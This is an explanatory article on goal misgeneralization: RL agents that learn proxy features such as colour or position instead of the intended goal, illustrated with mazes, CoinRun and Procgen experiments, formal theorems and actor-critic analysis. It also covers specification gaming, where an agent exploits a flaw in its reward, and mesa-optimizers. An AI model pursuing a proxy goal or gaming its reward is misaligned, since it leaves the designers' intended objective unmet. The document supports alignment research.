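# Contingent correlations in training data and the proxy features a model learns from them

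## What does it mean to learn the colour instead of the exit?

A machine-learning system can come to rely on a feature that accompanied success throughout training but did not define it. In the usual illustration, a designer trains a program to find its way out of computer-generated mazes, and the exit is green in every one. Once the program does this well, the designer tests it on a new maze with a grey exit and a green apple in a dead end. The program may go to the exit, or it may go to the apple without a wrong turn and stop there. A perfect training record is compatible with either behaviour, because the exit and the green spot were always in the same place in the training mazes.

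The example uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step the agent takes in an observation, such as a picture of the maze, and outputs an action, such as a move to the left. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The designer's code computes the reward, which here is 1 when the agent leaves the maze and 0 otherwise. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers so that actions that tended to bring reward become more likely.

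A level is one generated maze, with its walls, starting point and exit. The generator can produce unlimited levels, and the training distribution gives the probability of each kind. If the generator paints every exit green, levels with grey exits have probability zero, however much the walls vary. The intended objective is what the designer wants, which is getting out of the maze, and in this example the reward is given for exactly that.

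In the standard set-up, the training algorithm uses the reward between actions to adjust the policy, which never receives the reward when it picks an action. Mikulik (2019) explains in *Utility ≠ Reward* that such a reward therefore does not determine the agent's goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Training leaves the agent with dispositions that tended to precede reward. Dispositions to head for the exit and to head for green both fit that description.

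### The repainting test

Green correlates with reward in the training mazes, but the reward doesn't depend on it. If we repainted the exit of one training maze grey and changed nothing else, the reward code would still give 1 to an agent that walked out through it. If we painted a dead end green, an agent that went there would still get 0. But if we kept the original paint and bricked up the opening in the outer wall, no route through the maze would lead to a reward, because the reward depends partly on the exit being an opening in that wall.

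A contingent correlation is a link between a feature and reward that holds in the training data, even though changing the feature alone would not change the reward. A proxy feature, also called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature", predicts reward in training only because of such a correlation. Position, like colour, can be a proxy feature. If every exit in training is in the upper right corner, that corner predicts reward perfectly, but when the designer moves the exit to the lower left, the reward moves with it.

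A correlation is contingent when it comes from the settings of the level generator, which a designer or a change of surroundings can alter without changing the task. A contingent correlation can still be strong. Green may mark the exit in all of a million training levels, which makes it as good a predictor in those levels as the opening itself.

The test also depends on the reward function. Suppose another designer had written code that rewards the agent for touching green things, and had placed every green thing in an opening of the outer wall. Colour would then be the objective, and the opening would be the proxy feature. An agent could face the same mazes, make the same moves and collect the same rewards under both designers.

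Some misleading predictors of reward don't depend on a contingent correlation in this sense. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) also describes a maze in which an agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Unlike green paint, keys are necessary for reward. But keys were scarce in all the training levels, so an agent that learned to gather every key it could find would do well there. It would waste time in levels where keys are plentiful, and changing the colours would not have exposed this habit.

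### What can happen in a new maze

The maze with the grey exit and the green apple separates the two dispositions because following colour there earns less reward than following the objective. *Utility ≠ Reward* lists three things a trained agent might do in such a maze. It might ignore the distractor, here the apple, and reach the exit, which is the intended behaviour. It might break down, twitching or walking into walls, because nothing in training resembled what it now observes. This is a capability failure, since the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. Or it might go to the distractor reliably and by a sensible route, in maze after maze. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent can still get through mazes but pursues the proxy goal "go to the green thing" instead of the intended one.

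Talk of an agent's goal here describes its behaviour and carries no claim about an inner wish. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as the case where an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". To make "appears to" precise they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes. On the first, the path comes from an agent steering by some reward function *R*. On the second, it comes from a device, meaning a policy *d* that need not be aimed at anything. Each explanation assigns the path a probability:

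P(path | agent) = sum over all *R* of P(path | *R*) × prior(*R*)

P(path | device) = sum over all *d* of P(path | *d*) × prior(*d*)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher, on average, than the second. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate goal a probability proportional to P(path | *R*) × prior(*R*), so the same calculation also indicates which goal the agent seems to be pursuing.

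Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a gridworld, a small map divided into squares, with four possible moves. They counted every accessible square as a possible goal and computed both probabilities for four kinds of path. The table shows the probabilities as negative logarithms, so the explanation with the lower number is the better one.

| Kind of path | Agent | Device | Resulting probability of "agent" |
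|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal where they were in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; the policy walks to the old spot | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; the policy gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| The policy finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation clearly classes the policy that walks to the old spot as an agent, along with the policy that solves the task. Only the reward distinguishes the two. The policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck is not classed as an agent. This is a convincing check on the concept, but it is hardly a tool for larger systems because, as Langosco and colleagues note, a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and the sums quickly become intractable.

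Outside a gridworld, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from poor perception. An agent that walks to the apple may not have recognized a grey opening as an exit at all. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed treating competence and alignment as two separate axes of robustness to new surroundings, and conceded that neither had an obvious measure.

The distinction still matters because the two failures call for different responses. An agent that bumps into walls does limited damage, and better training in navigation will probably help it. The same training makes an agent with the wrong goal reach the apple faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward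 model is systematically biased, the same improvement may increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Mikulik concluded that it may be better if some systems become thoroughly confused in new situations than if they stay competent.

### Where the example comes from

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries back to at least 2016. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) described an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. It defined one reward function that gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and another that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two are equivalent on the training distribution, but among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might follow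 either.

Those were doors inside a maze task, and no exit was mentioned. *2-D Robustness*, from 30 August of that year, separates the two kinds of failure but contains no maze. The exit seems to first appear in *Utility ≠ Reward*, dated 5 September 2019, where the agent is rewarded for reaching an exit door that is always red in training. In the test mazes, the exits are blue and there are red distractors elsewhere. The exit's colour was changed to green later. The version in which the exit is always in the same corner resembles the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze and credit Hubinger with the idea.

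The maze example was at first a thought experiment. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, called for a real experiment that would train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives call for different actions and record which one it follows. He wanted to know what sorts of proxies models favour and under which conditions, which the maze example alone can't show.

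The vocabulary changed over time. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with mesa-optimizers, their term for learned networks that themselves search for high-scoring options. They distinguished outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the reward and what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, which means closing the gap between the reward and the objective that guides the learned network's search. Langosco and colleagues dropped the requirement of an internal search because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without one. An early version of their work used the phrase "objective robustness failure", but they later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with faults in the reward.

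Image classification has a close counterpart, shortcut learning, which Geirhos and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier learns from labelled pictures instead of rewards, but its labels can also correlate with irrelevant features by accident. The introductory essay *Inner Alignment* gives the example of a cat detector trained on photographs in which every cat is white, so it may come to rely partly on whiteness. Much of what researchers know about proxy features comes from work on images. When a classifier errs, though, it is often hard to tell whether it lacked a skill or applied a skill to the wrong feature. An agent in a maze leaves a whole path, which is much easier to interpret if it leads efficiently to the apple in maze after maze.

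### When the reward itself is wrong

So far the reward has been correct. In reward misspecification, the designer writes a reward for the wrong thing, and the result can look similar from outside. Suppose the designer knows that all exits are green and, for ease, writes code that gives a reward of 1 for touching anything green. In the new maze the agent goes to the apple, but this time it receives full reward because the mistake is in the code.

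*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, where an agent exploits an unforeseen flaw in its objective. Langosco and colleagues give a practical way to tell the two apart, which is to check how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores well if the reward was misspecified and poorly if the agent misgeneralized its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly even from that.

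Not everyone accepts that the reward was sound in the green-exit case. The essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) argues that training optimizes expected reward over the training levels, so the levels are part of the specification, just as the code is. If a policy behaves badly after training, either it was optimal on the training levels, and those levels and that reward were a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted, or it was not optimal, and the training algorithm fell short. Going for green is optimal when every exit is green and nothing else is, so by this argument the failure is one of outer alignment.

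A commenter objected that training never matches deployment exactly, so in practice every failure after training would then count as an outer one. Hubinger replied that his own definition takes the expectation over all data, not only the training levels. Under that definition, going for green is not optimal, because the code gives no reward at the apple. An update to the essay concedes that much of the dispute was about what the terms "outer" and "inner" covered. Professional researchers also apply the terms inconsistently. *Pop quiz* presented two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority classed the first as outer misalignment and almost all classed the second as inner, although the second was the same scenario with more information.

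Whatever label they prefer for the maze case, both sides can agree on the more important point that the designer chose both the reward code and the training levels. The code is correct in the sense that it would give the right reward in any maze, whether the exit was green or grey. But because every exit in the training levels was green, training didn't determine what the agent would do at a grey one.

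## Why does reward not separate the exit from its colour?

Two possible policies both solve the training mazes. The exit-seeker heads for the opening in the outer wall, and the colour-seeker heads for whatever is green. In any maze where the exit is the only green thing, both take the same shortest route to it and earn a reward of 1 for leaving. Their observations, actions and rewards are therefore the same at every step.

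Nothing in these records would lead a training algorithm to favour either policy. More mazes don't change this, because each new maze with a green exit adds 1 to both totals. A larger reward doesn't help either, because both policies receive it. If the designer held back 200 mazes from the same generator for a final test, the two policies would tie on those as well.

Seeking the exit and seeking its colour earn the same reward in training, but training still ends with one particular network. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's adjustable numbers that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting numbers, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

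Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalise the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Green exits make the maze task ambiguous between "reach the exit" and "reach something green". Suppose a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, and pursuing the second objective elsewhere sometimes gives very poor results by the standard of the first. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then output an agent that competently pursues the second objective in new situations.

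The proof is short because it assumes that training may produce any optimal agent, and a colour-seeker is one. Real training methods are more likely to produce some optimal agents than others, so we can't infer from this result how often a colour-seeker will appear. But if something prevents one from appearing, it must be something other than the reward earned in those mazes.

The argument also holds outside mazes, and with perfect feedback. In one example from the same paper, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all right in training. The agent may learn to predict whether code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is, and either would give it a perfect score in training. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

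### The generator as a common cause

The generator places both the opening and the green paint, and only the opening leads to reward. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, because it makes two things occur together although neither affects the other. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) presents a formal model with the same structure, in which an unobserved confounder influences several features of the agent's surroundings but not the reward function.

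A diagram of this would have an arrow from the opening to the reward and none from the paint. The training data would fit an arrow from the paint equally well, so we would need something like the repainting test to tell which diagram is right.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from the results of its actions, but it cannot run this test by itself because those actions only move it around the maze. Finding no reward in a dead end rules out some policies, but the dead end lacks both the opening and the paint. The agent never finds one without the other, however long it explores.

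*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies a related problem in programs that learn by copying an expert. These programs are trained on recordings of what the expert saw and did, and learn to predict the expert's action from the view. The paper's example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light only comes on once the car is already braking. A second network with the dashboard masked out also fits the recordings, but it has to predict braking from things like a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

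Experiments have shown the same fault as the illustration. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, where the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen, the learner became better at predicting the expert in recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a simulated car. A version that saw the car's past positions had lower prediction error on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). These results are strong evidence that a held-out test from the same source as the training data can miss the fault entirely.

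Their remedy is to intervene, since switching the brake light on by hand and watching whether the expert brakes would show whether the light causes the braking. In practice, they train a single network that can treat any subset of the input features as the causes of the expert's actions, which gives 2ⁿ candidates for *n* features. They then narrow these down by asking the expert about situations in which the candidates disagree, or by letting the candidates act and comparing the rewards.

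The last option would not work in the green mazes, because a colour-seeker can run through all-green mazes indefinitely without losing reward. A policy that waits for the brake light does badly as soon as it has to drive, so reward in the ordinary environment exposes it. The imitation experiments are also limited evidence about ordinary tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated their method in simplified environments with the misleading variable added on purpose.

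Sometimes the agent's own habits create the correlation. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes one path for green and another for purple, it can tell from its location which signal it saw and can safely forget the signal. Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Average reward fell because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

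The agent could have discovered the difference in those levels, because if it had kept wandering between the two paths, it would have found that location alone was not enough. So reward can separate two policies only in situations the agent visits, and a narrow routine can hide a difference that exists in the environment. When every exit is green, the environment itself contains no such difference, so more exploration would not uncover one.

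*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that reinforcement-learning agents usually learn in the same environment in which researchers test them, so people seldom worry about whether the training samples are representative. It also suggests treating the hidden common cause as a setting that can be changed. In the maze, this would mean changing the generator so that the paint and the opening do not always appear together.

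### A thousand mazes

Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 mazes the designer makes the exit grey and puts a green object in a dead end. Reaching the exit still earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns any reward. The exit-seeker leaves all 1,000 mazes and averages 1.00. The colour-seeker leaves 980, stands next to the green object in the other 20 until time runs out, and averages 0.98.

| Mazes in which the green object is not the exit | Exit-seeker's average | Colour-seeker's average | Gap |
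|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The colour-seeker is the same policy in all three rows. The gap is the share of exceptional mazes multiplied by the reward lost in each:

gap = share of exceptions × loss per exception

If an agent is trained under the conditions in the first or second row and then deployed under those in the third, its score will drop from near perfect to almost zero, even though the agent itself has not changed.

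An average of 0.98 is also hard to interpret. An exit-seeker that gets lost in one maze out of fifty, whatever the colours, would score 0.98 too, and would still do so if 90% of the mazes were exceptions. A designer who looks only at the training average can't tell this agent from the colour-seeker, and would probably be pleased with either.

The training algorithm also has difficulty telling the two policies apart. The exit-seeker now has a higher average reward, so an algorithm that always found the policy with the highest average would reject the colour-seeker, but actual training works from limited samples. If 2% of mazes are exceptions and the algorithm draws 50 at random for a batch, there is about a 36% chance that the batch contains no exceptions. Training also usually stops once scores are high and are no longer rising much.

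### When the wrong goal is close enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They start by classifying levels. Write *R* for the true goal, *R′* for the proxy goal, and V(π, *R*) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in a given level if *R* does the paying. (Their version discounts later rewards, which the maze example leaves out.)

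A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes V(π, *R′*) also maximizes V(π, *R*), where *R′* rewards the proxy and *R* rewards the true goal. Training on such a level therefore does not teach a model to drop the proxy. A maze with a green exit and no other green object is non-distinguishing.

A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes V(π, *R′*) falls short of the best possible V(π, *R*) by more than *C*. In a maze with a grey exit and a green apple in a dead end, the colour-seeker gets a reward of 0 when the maximum is 1, so the level is *C*-distinguishing for any *C* below 1.

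The definitions are deliberately asymmetric. Imagine a maze with two exits at equal distances, one green and one grey. The exit-seeker may use either and the colour-seeker always picks the green one, so an observer could see them behave differently. The level still counts as non-distinguishing because the colour-seeker loses no reward. A level is C-distinguishing if "at least one policy" that follows the proxy loses more than *C* in reward. In a maze with a green exit and a green apple equally far away, one colour-seeker might go to the apple and another to the exit. The first makes the level C-distinguishing even though the second loses no reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. When *C* is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. When *C* is larger, there can be levels in between, where following the proxy loses some reward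 but no more than *C*.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. The C-distinguishing share rises to β in deployment. The case of most interest has α close to 0 and β close to 1. The thousand mazes fit this pattern, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.9.

The last ingredient is the optimizer's tolerance, ε. Since training has finite resources, Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that it finds the best policy. They assume only that it finds some policy whose average reward in training is within ε of the best. Their Theorem 1 covers goals that are scaled so that total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and it can be put as follows:

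If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average reward in training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than β × *C* short of the best average reward for the true goal.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level and, in C-distinguishing levels, does so in one of the ways that lose more than *C*. In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, by definition. The other levels make up a share α, and it can lose at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α. Since α is no larger than ε, the policy is within tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than *C* in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than β × *C*.

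In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 is enough to admit the colour-seeker. If we set *C* at 0.99, the theorem guarantees that some policy loses more than 0.891 on average in deployment, and the colour-seeker's actual loss is 0.90. If no training maze is an exception, α is 0 and the condition holds even for ε = 0. The two policies then tie on training reward, as they did at the start, so even perfect optimization would not rule out the colour-seeker.

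The theorem shows that training reward may not distinguish a misgeneralizing policy from a good one, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce a misgeneralizing policy. Many policies fall within the tolerance, including the exit-seeker and a policy that solves the 980 ordinary mazes but runs in circles in the other 20. Which of these a real network learns depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues note they don't model. Langosco and colleagues also expect inductive bias to decide most cases, since they consider a proxy that correlates with the objective in training necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization.

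α = ε is also not a safe threshold. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the policy loses the whole reward on an exceptional level. If the green apple were only a detour that reduced the reward by a tenth, the colour-seeker would lose just 0.02 on average even if a fifth of all training mazes were exceptions. ε stands for everything that keeps training from reaching the optimum, so nobody sets it and it is hard to measure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training against the levels where a policy misses the most reward does not have the same weakness.

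Shah and colleagues offer a practical case in which the evidence was available in training but ignoring it barely reduced the reward. In their gridworld, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster collides with it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around and shields were almost always useful. In tests of 200 steps, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, although the monsters were often gone later in the test. The first agent had earned reward for apples in training and never for a shield. But always preferring shields scored well over 25 steps, so the agent had little incentive to learn when to stop.

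### Working out the goal from behaviour

Training leaves the goal open, so the designer might try to infer it by watching the finished agent. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would make the agent's behaviour optimal. It has long had its own identifiability problem, which Amin and Singh (2016) divide into two parts in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

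Amin and Singh call one part of this ambiguity representational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every square of a map, does not change what an agent should do, so no behaviour can reveal the difference. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. They consider this part unavoidable but mostly harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents.

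The other part, experimental unidentifiability, arises because the observer has seen too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of a small maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value another square *y*, though less, and pass through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows it. The observed behaviour fits both explanations. Rearranging the walls distinguishes them, and in one of the new mazes the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. Amin and Singh show that if the experimenter can alter the environment without restriction, the number of experiments needed for a given precision grows only logarithmically with the number of squares.

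Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent's reward function is fixed but the observer doesn't know it. The parallel is close, though in the green mazes the designer knows the reward function and doesn't know what the trained network will do. A maze with a grey exit and a green apple helps with both problems. An observer can use it to test which account of the agent is right, but the test doesn't change the agent. If the designer adds the maze to the training set, one policy earns more reward than the other.

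Amin and Singh also assume that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward function in every maze, but a trained network might not. If the reward does not cover mazes with grey exits and green apples, the network's choices in them could be haphazard, and there would be no single goal to infer.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, checked this for 108 agents trained in small mazes. Each training maze contained one object, which the agent had to reach. After training each agent on one object, or on two in succession, they tested it in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen. They ran 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs and counted how often the agent reached each object first. They note that the training objective did not constrain these choices. They then fitted one score per object for each agent, using three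 quarters of the data, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

So these agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations where training had given them no reason to prefer anything. That makes it more plausible to say they have a goal that a few well-chosen mazes could reveal. But consistency does not show which goal they have, because an agent that always ranks green things above exits would be just as consistent.

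## What do agents do when the goal moves?

Langosco and colleagues ran experiments on a version of the green exit thought experiment in which position is the proxy feature. They trained agents in levels where the reward was always in the same place, then moved it. They used Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates every level. Its designers wanted to test whether agents learn to play or just memorize, so the levels differ widely in layout and difficulty. Langosco and colleagues kept that variety and fixed only the reward's position during training.

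Varied training levels matter because an agent trained on too few layouts tends to memorize a sequence of moves. It then fails in a new level before anyone can tell what goal it had. Langosco and colleagues therefore list this variety as a precondition for goal misgeneralization.

All the agents had the same basic design, which takes the current screen image as input and keeps no memory of earlier ones. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that shows where its pattern occurs. Two smaller networks, called heads, use these channels. The actor head outputs a probability for each possible action, and the critic head outputs a single number, called the value, that estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm, adjusts both heads together. Unless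 they say otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the attempt. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random spot that the agent could reach.

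The trained agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the training with different random seeds. In their conference slides, they distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the images the agent received.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would touch if the coins were invisible. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed fewer coins than it would have if they were invisible. So the coin seems to have influenced the agent's path to some extent, and their statement that the agent generally ignores the coin "completely" is a little too strong.

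*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a more formal test of whether such an agent was pursuing the coin. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed. The CoinRun agent keeps running to the end of the level even when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get it, since it stops heading for the end once the coin is right in front of it. The test assumes that the observer and the agent share a causal model of the game, and that the observer can change the game as needed to try the relevant cases.

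### "Move right" or "go to the wall"?

The agent ran past the coin, which rules out getting the coin as its goal but leaves several others. Every training level ended with the agent as far right as it could go and next to a tall wall, so both "move right" and "go to the wall" would explain the test runs. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately and found that a different explanation fit each.

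To study the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared the values it gave to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the value, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This second result is weaker evidence, as they warn that such maps are hard to interpret and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

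A high value near the end was correct in training. The critic estimates future reward with a discount of 0.999 per step. If an agent always gets the coin, a position 100 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, and a position one step away is worth 9.99. Training also rescales the rewards, which changes these numbers but not their order. To estimate the values correctly, the critic needs some sign of how near the end is. The coin and the wall were equally good signs because they always came into view together. The comparison of images suggests that the critic relied on the wall, or on something else found at the end of a level.

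To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and the agent then kept walking right.

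The actor's proxy is therefore moving right, while the critic's is reaching the wall. A goal of reaching the wall can't explain what the actor did. "Move right" may not count as a goal on the far side of the wall either, since the agent had never been there and the network may have been producing the action that was most often correct in training. The description fits well on the near side, where the agent had to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to keep moving right.

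### Why the actor and the critic disagree

The disagreement may seem odd, because the actor learns partly from the critic. After each action, PPO compares the critic's value before and after it:

δ = reward + 0.999 × V(next state) − V(current state)

If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted. PPO adds this δ to those of the following steps, giving later ones less weight, and makes the action more likely if the total is positive. The critic's values therefore help shape the actor.

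But PPO makes this comparison only in states that the agent visits. In training, the agent could never get past the end wall, and everywhere else, moving right and moving towards the wall were the same thing, so no training step could have corrected an actor that would walk on past the wall. After training, the actor picks actions without any influence from the critic.

The two heads also have different tasks. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, and more recent work suggests a possible source. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an actor needs features for choosing actions, while a critic needs features for predicting reward. The actor and critic shared a network here, which can make the two interfere with each other.

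*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an ideal representation for the critic should generally carry more information about which level the agent is in than an ideal representation for the actor. This is because the value of a state depends on everything that may still happen in the current level, while the best next action often does not. The paper also gives a small example in which the critic's ideal representation lacks the information needed to choose the best action.

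In CoinRun, the best action is nearly always to go right, jumping where necessary, so an actor can do well without any landmark. The critic has to estimate how much of the level is left, and the end wall is a good landmark for that. This account fits the results, but it is a conjecture, because neither of these later works examined the CoinRun agents.

Because of this disagreement, a designer who inspects only the critic may not find out what the actor has learned. Even if the critic values the coin correctly in every situation, the actor may have learned something else, and Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization could then occur.

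### Keys and chests

The coin's position in CoinRun doesn't affect its reward, but keys do help the agent earn reward in the keys-and-chests maze, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from another Procgen game. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

When a level has three keys and six chests, every key can open a chest, so it makes sense to collect them all. Half the keys are useless when there are six keys and three chests, but in the test levels the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. The extra keys brought no reward, and the delay slightly reduced the discounted reward. The game displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach those.

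The link between keys and reward is only partly contingent. Every level requires some keys, but an extra key lets the agent open another chest only where keys are scarce, and that scarcity was a setting of the generator. The agent acted as if an extra key always meant another chest.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". One reason they suggest is that the agent comes across keys more often than it earns a reward, so collecting keys may be easier to learn. The agent might instead have learned a fixed order of keys first and chests afterwards, which would lose little reward when there are few keys to find. Either way, the lesson is harder to apply than the one from CoinRun, where moving the coin around would be enough to show that its position is irrelevant. Here the designer would have to notice that a key's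 usefulness depends on how many keys there are.

### Cheese in the corner

In Procgen's maze game, the agent is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then tested the agent with it at random spots. The mouse went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

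These mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and the route to the corner may well go left or down for a while. A mouse that only moved up and right would soon run into a wall. The mouse had to find its way through a maze it had never seen, so this is a much clearer case of goal misgeneralization than of lost competence.

We cannot tell from the behaviour whether the network detects the cheese and passes it by or contains no information about it. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

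Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this for a close relative of the corner agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks on mazes where the cheese could appear on any free square of a corner region. The region was 1 × 1 for the first network, 2 × 2 for the second and so on. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 × 5 network, which has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers.

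The choice of network affects what we can conclude from the results. If the cheese is always on one square, going to that square solves every training maze. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, an agent that only goes to the corner will often miss it, so detecting the cheese, at least nearby, would have increased the network's reward in training. The 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, and Mini and colleagues excluded them from their statistics.

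### When the mouse chooses the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the 5 × 5 network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. Although this network misgeneralizes, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs.

The choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model, a logistic regression, to three distances:

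- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese as any of these grew. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out runs, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

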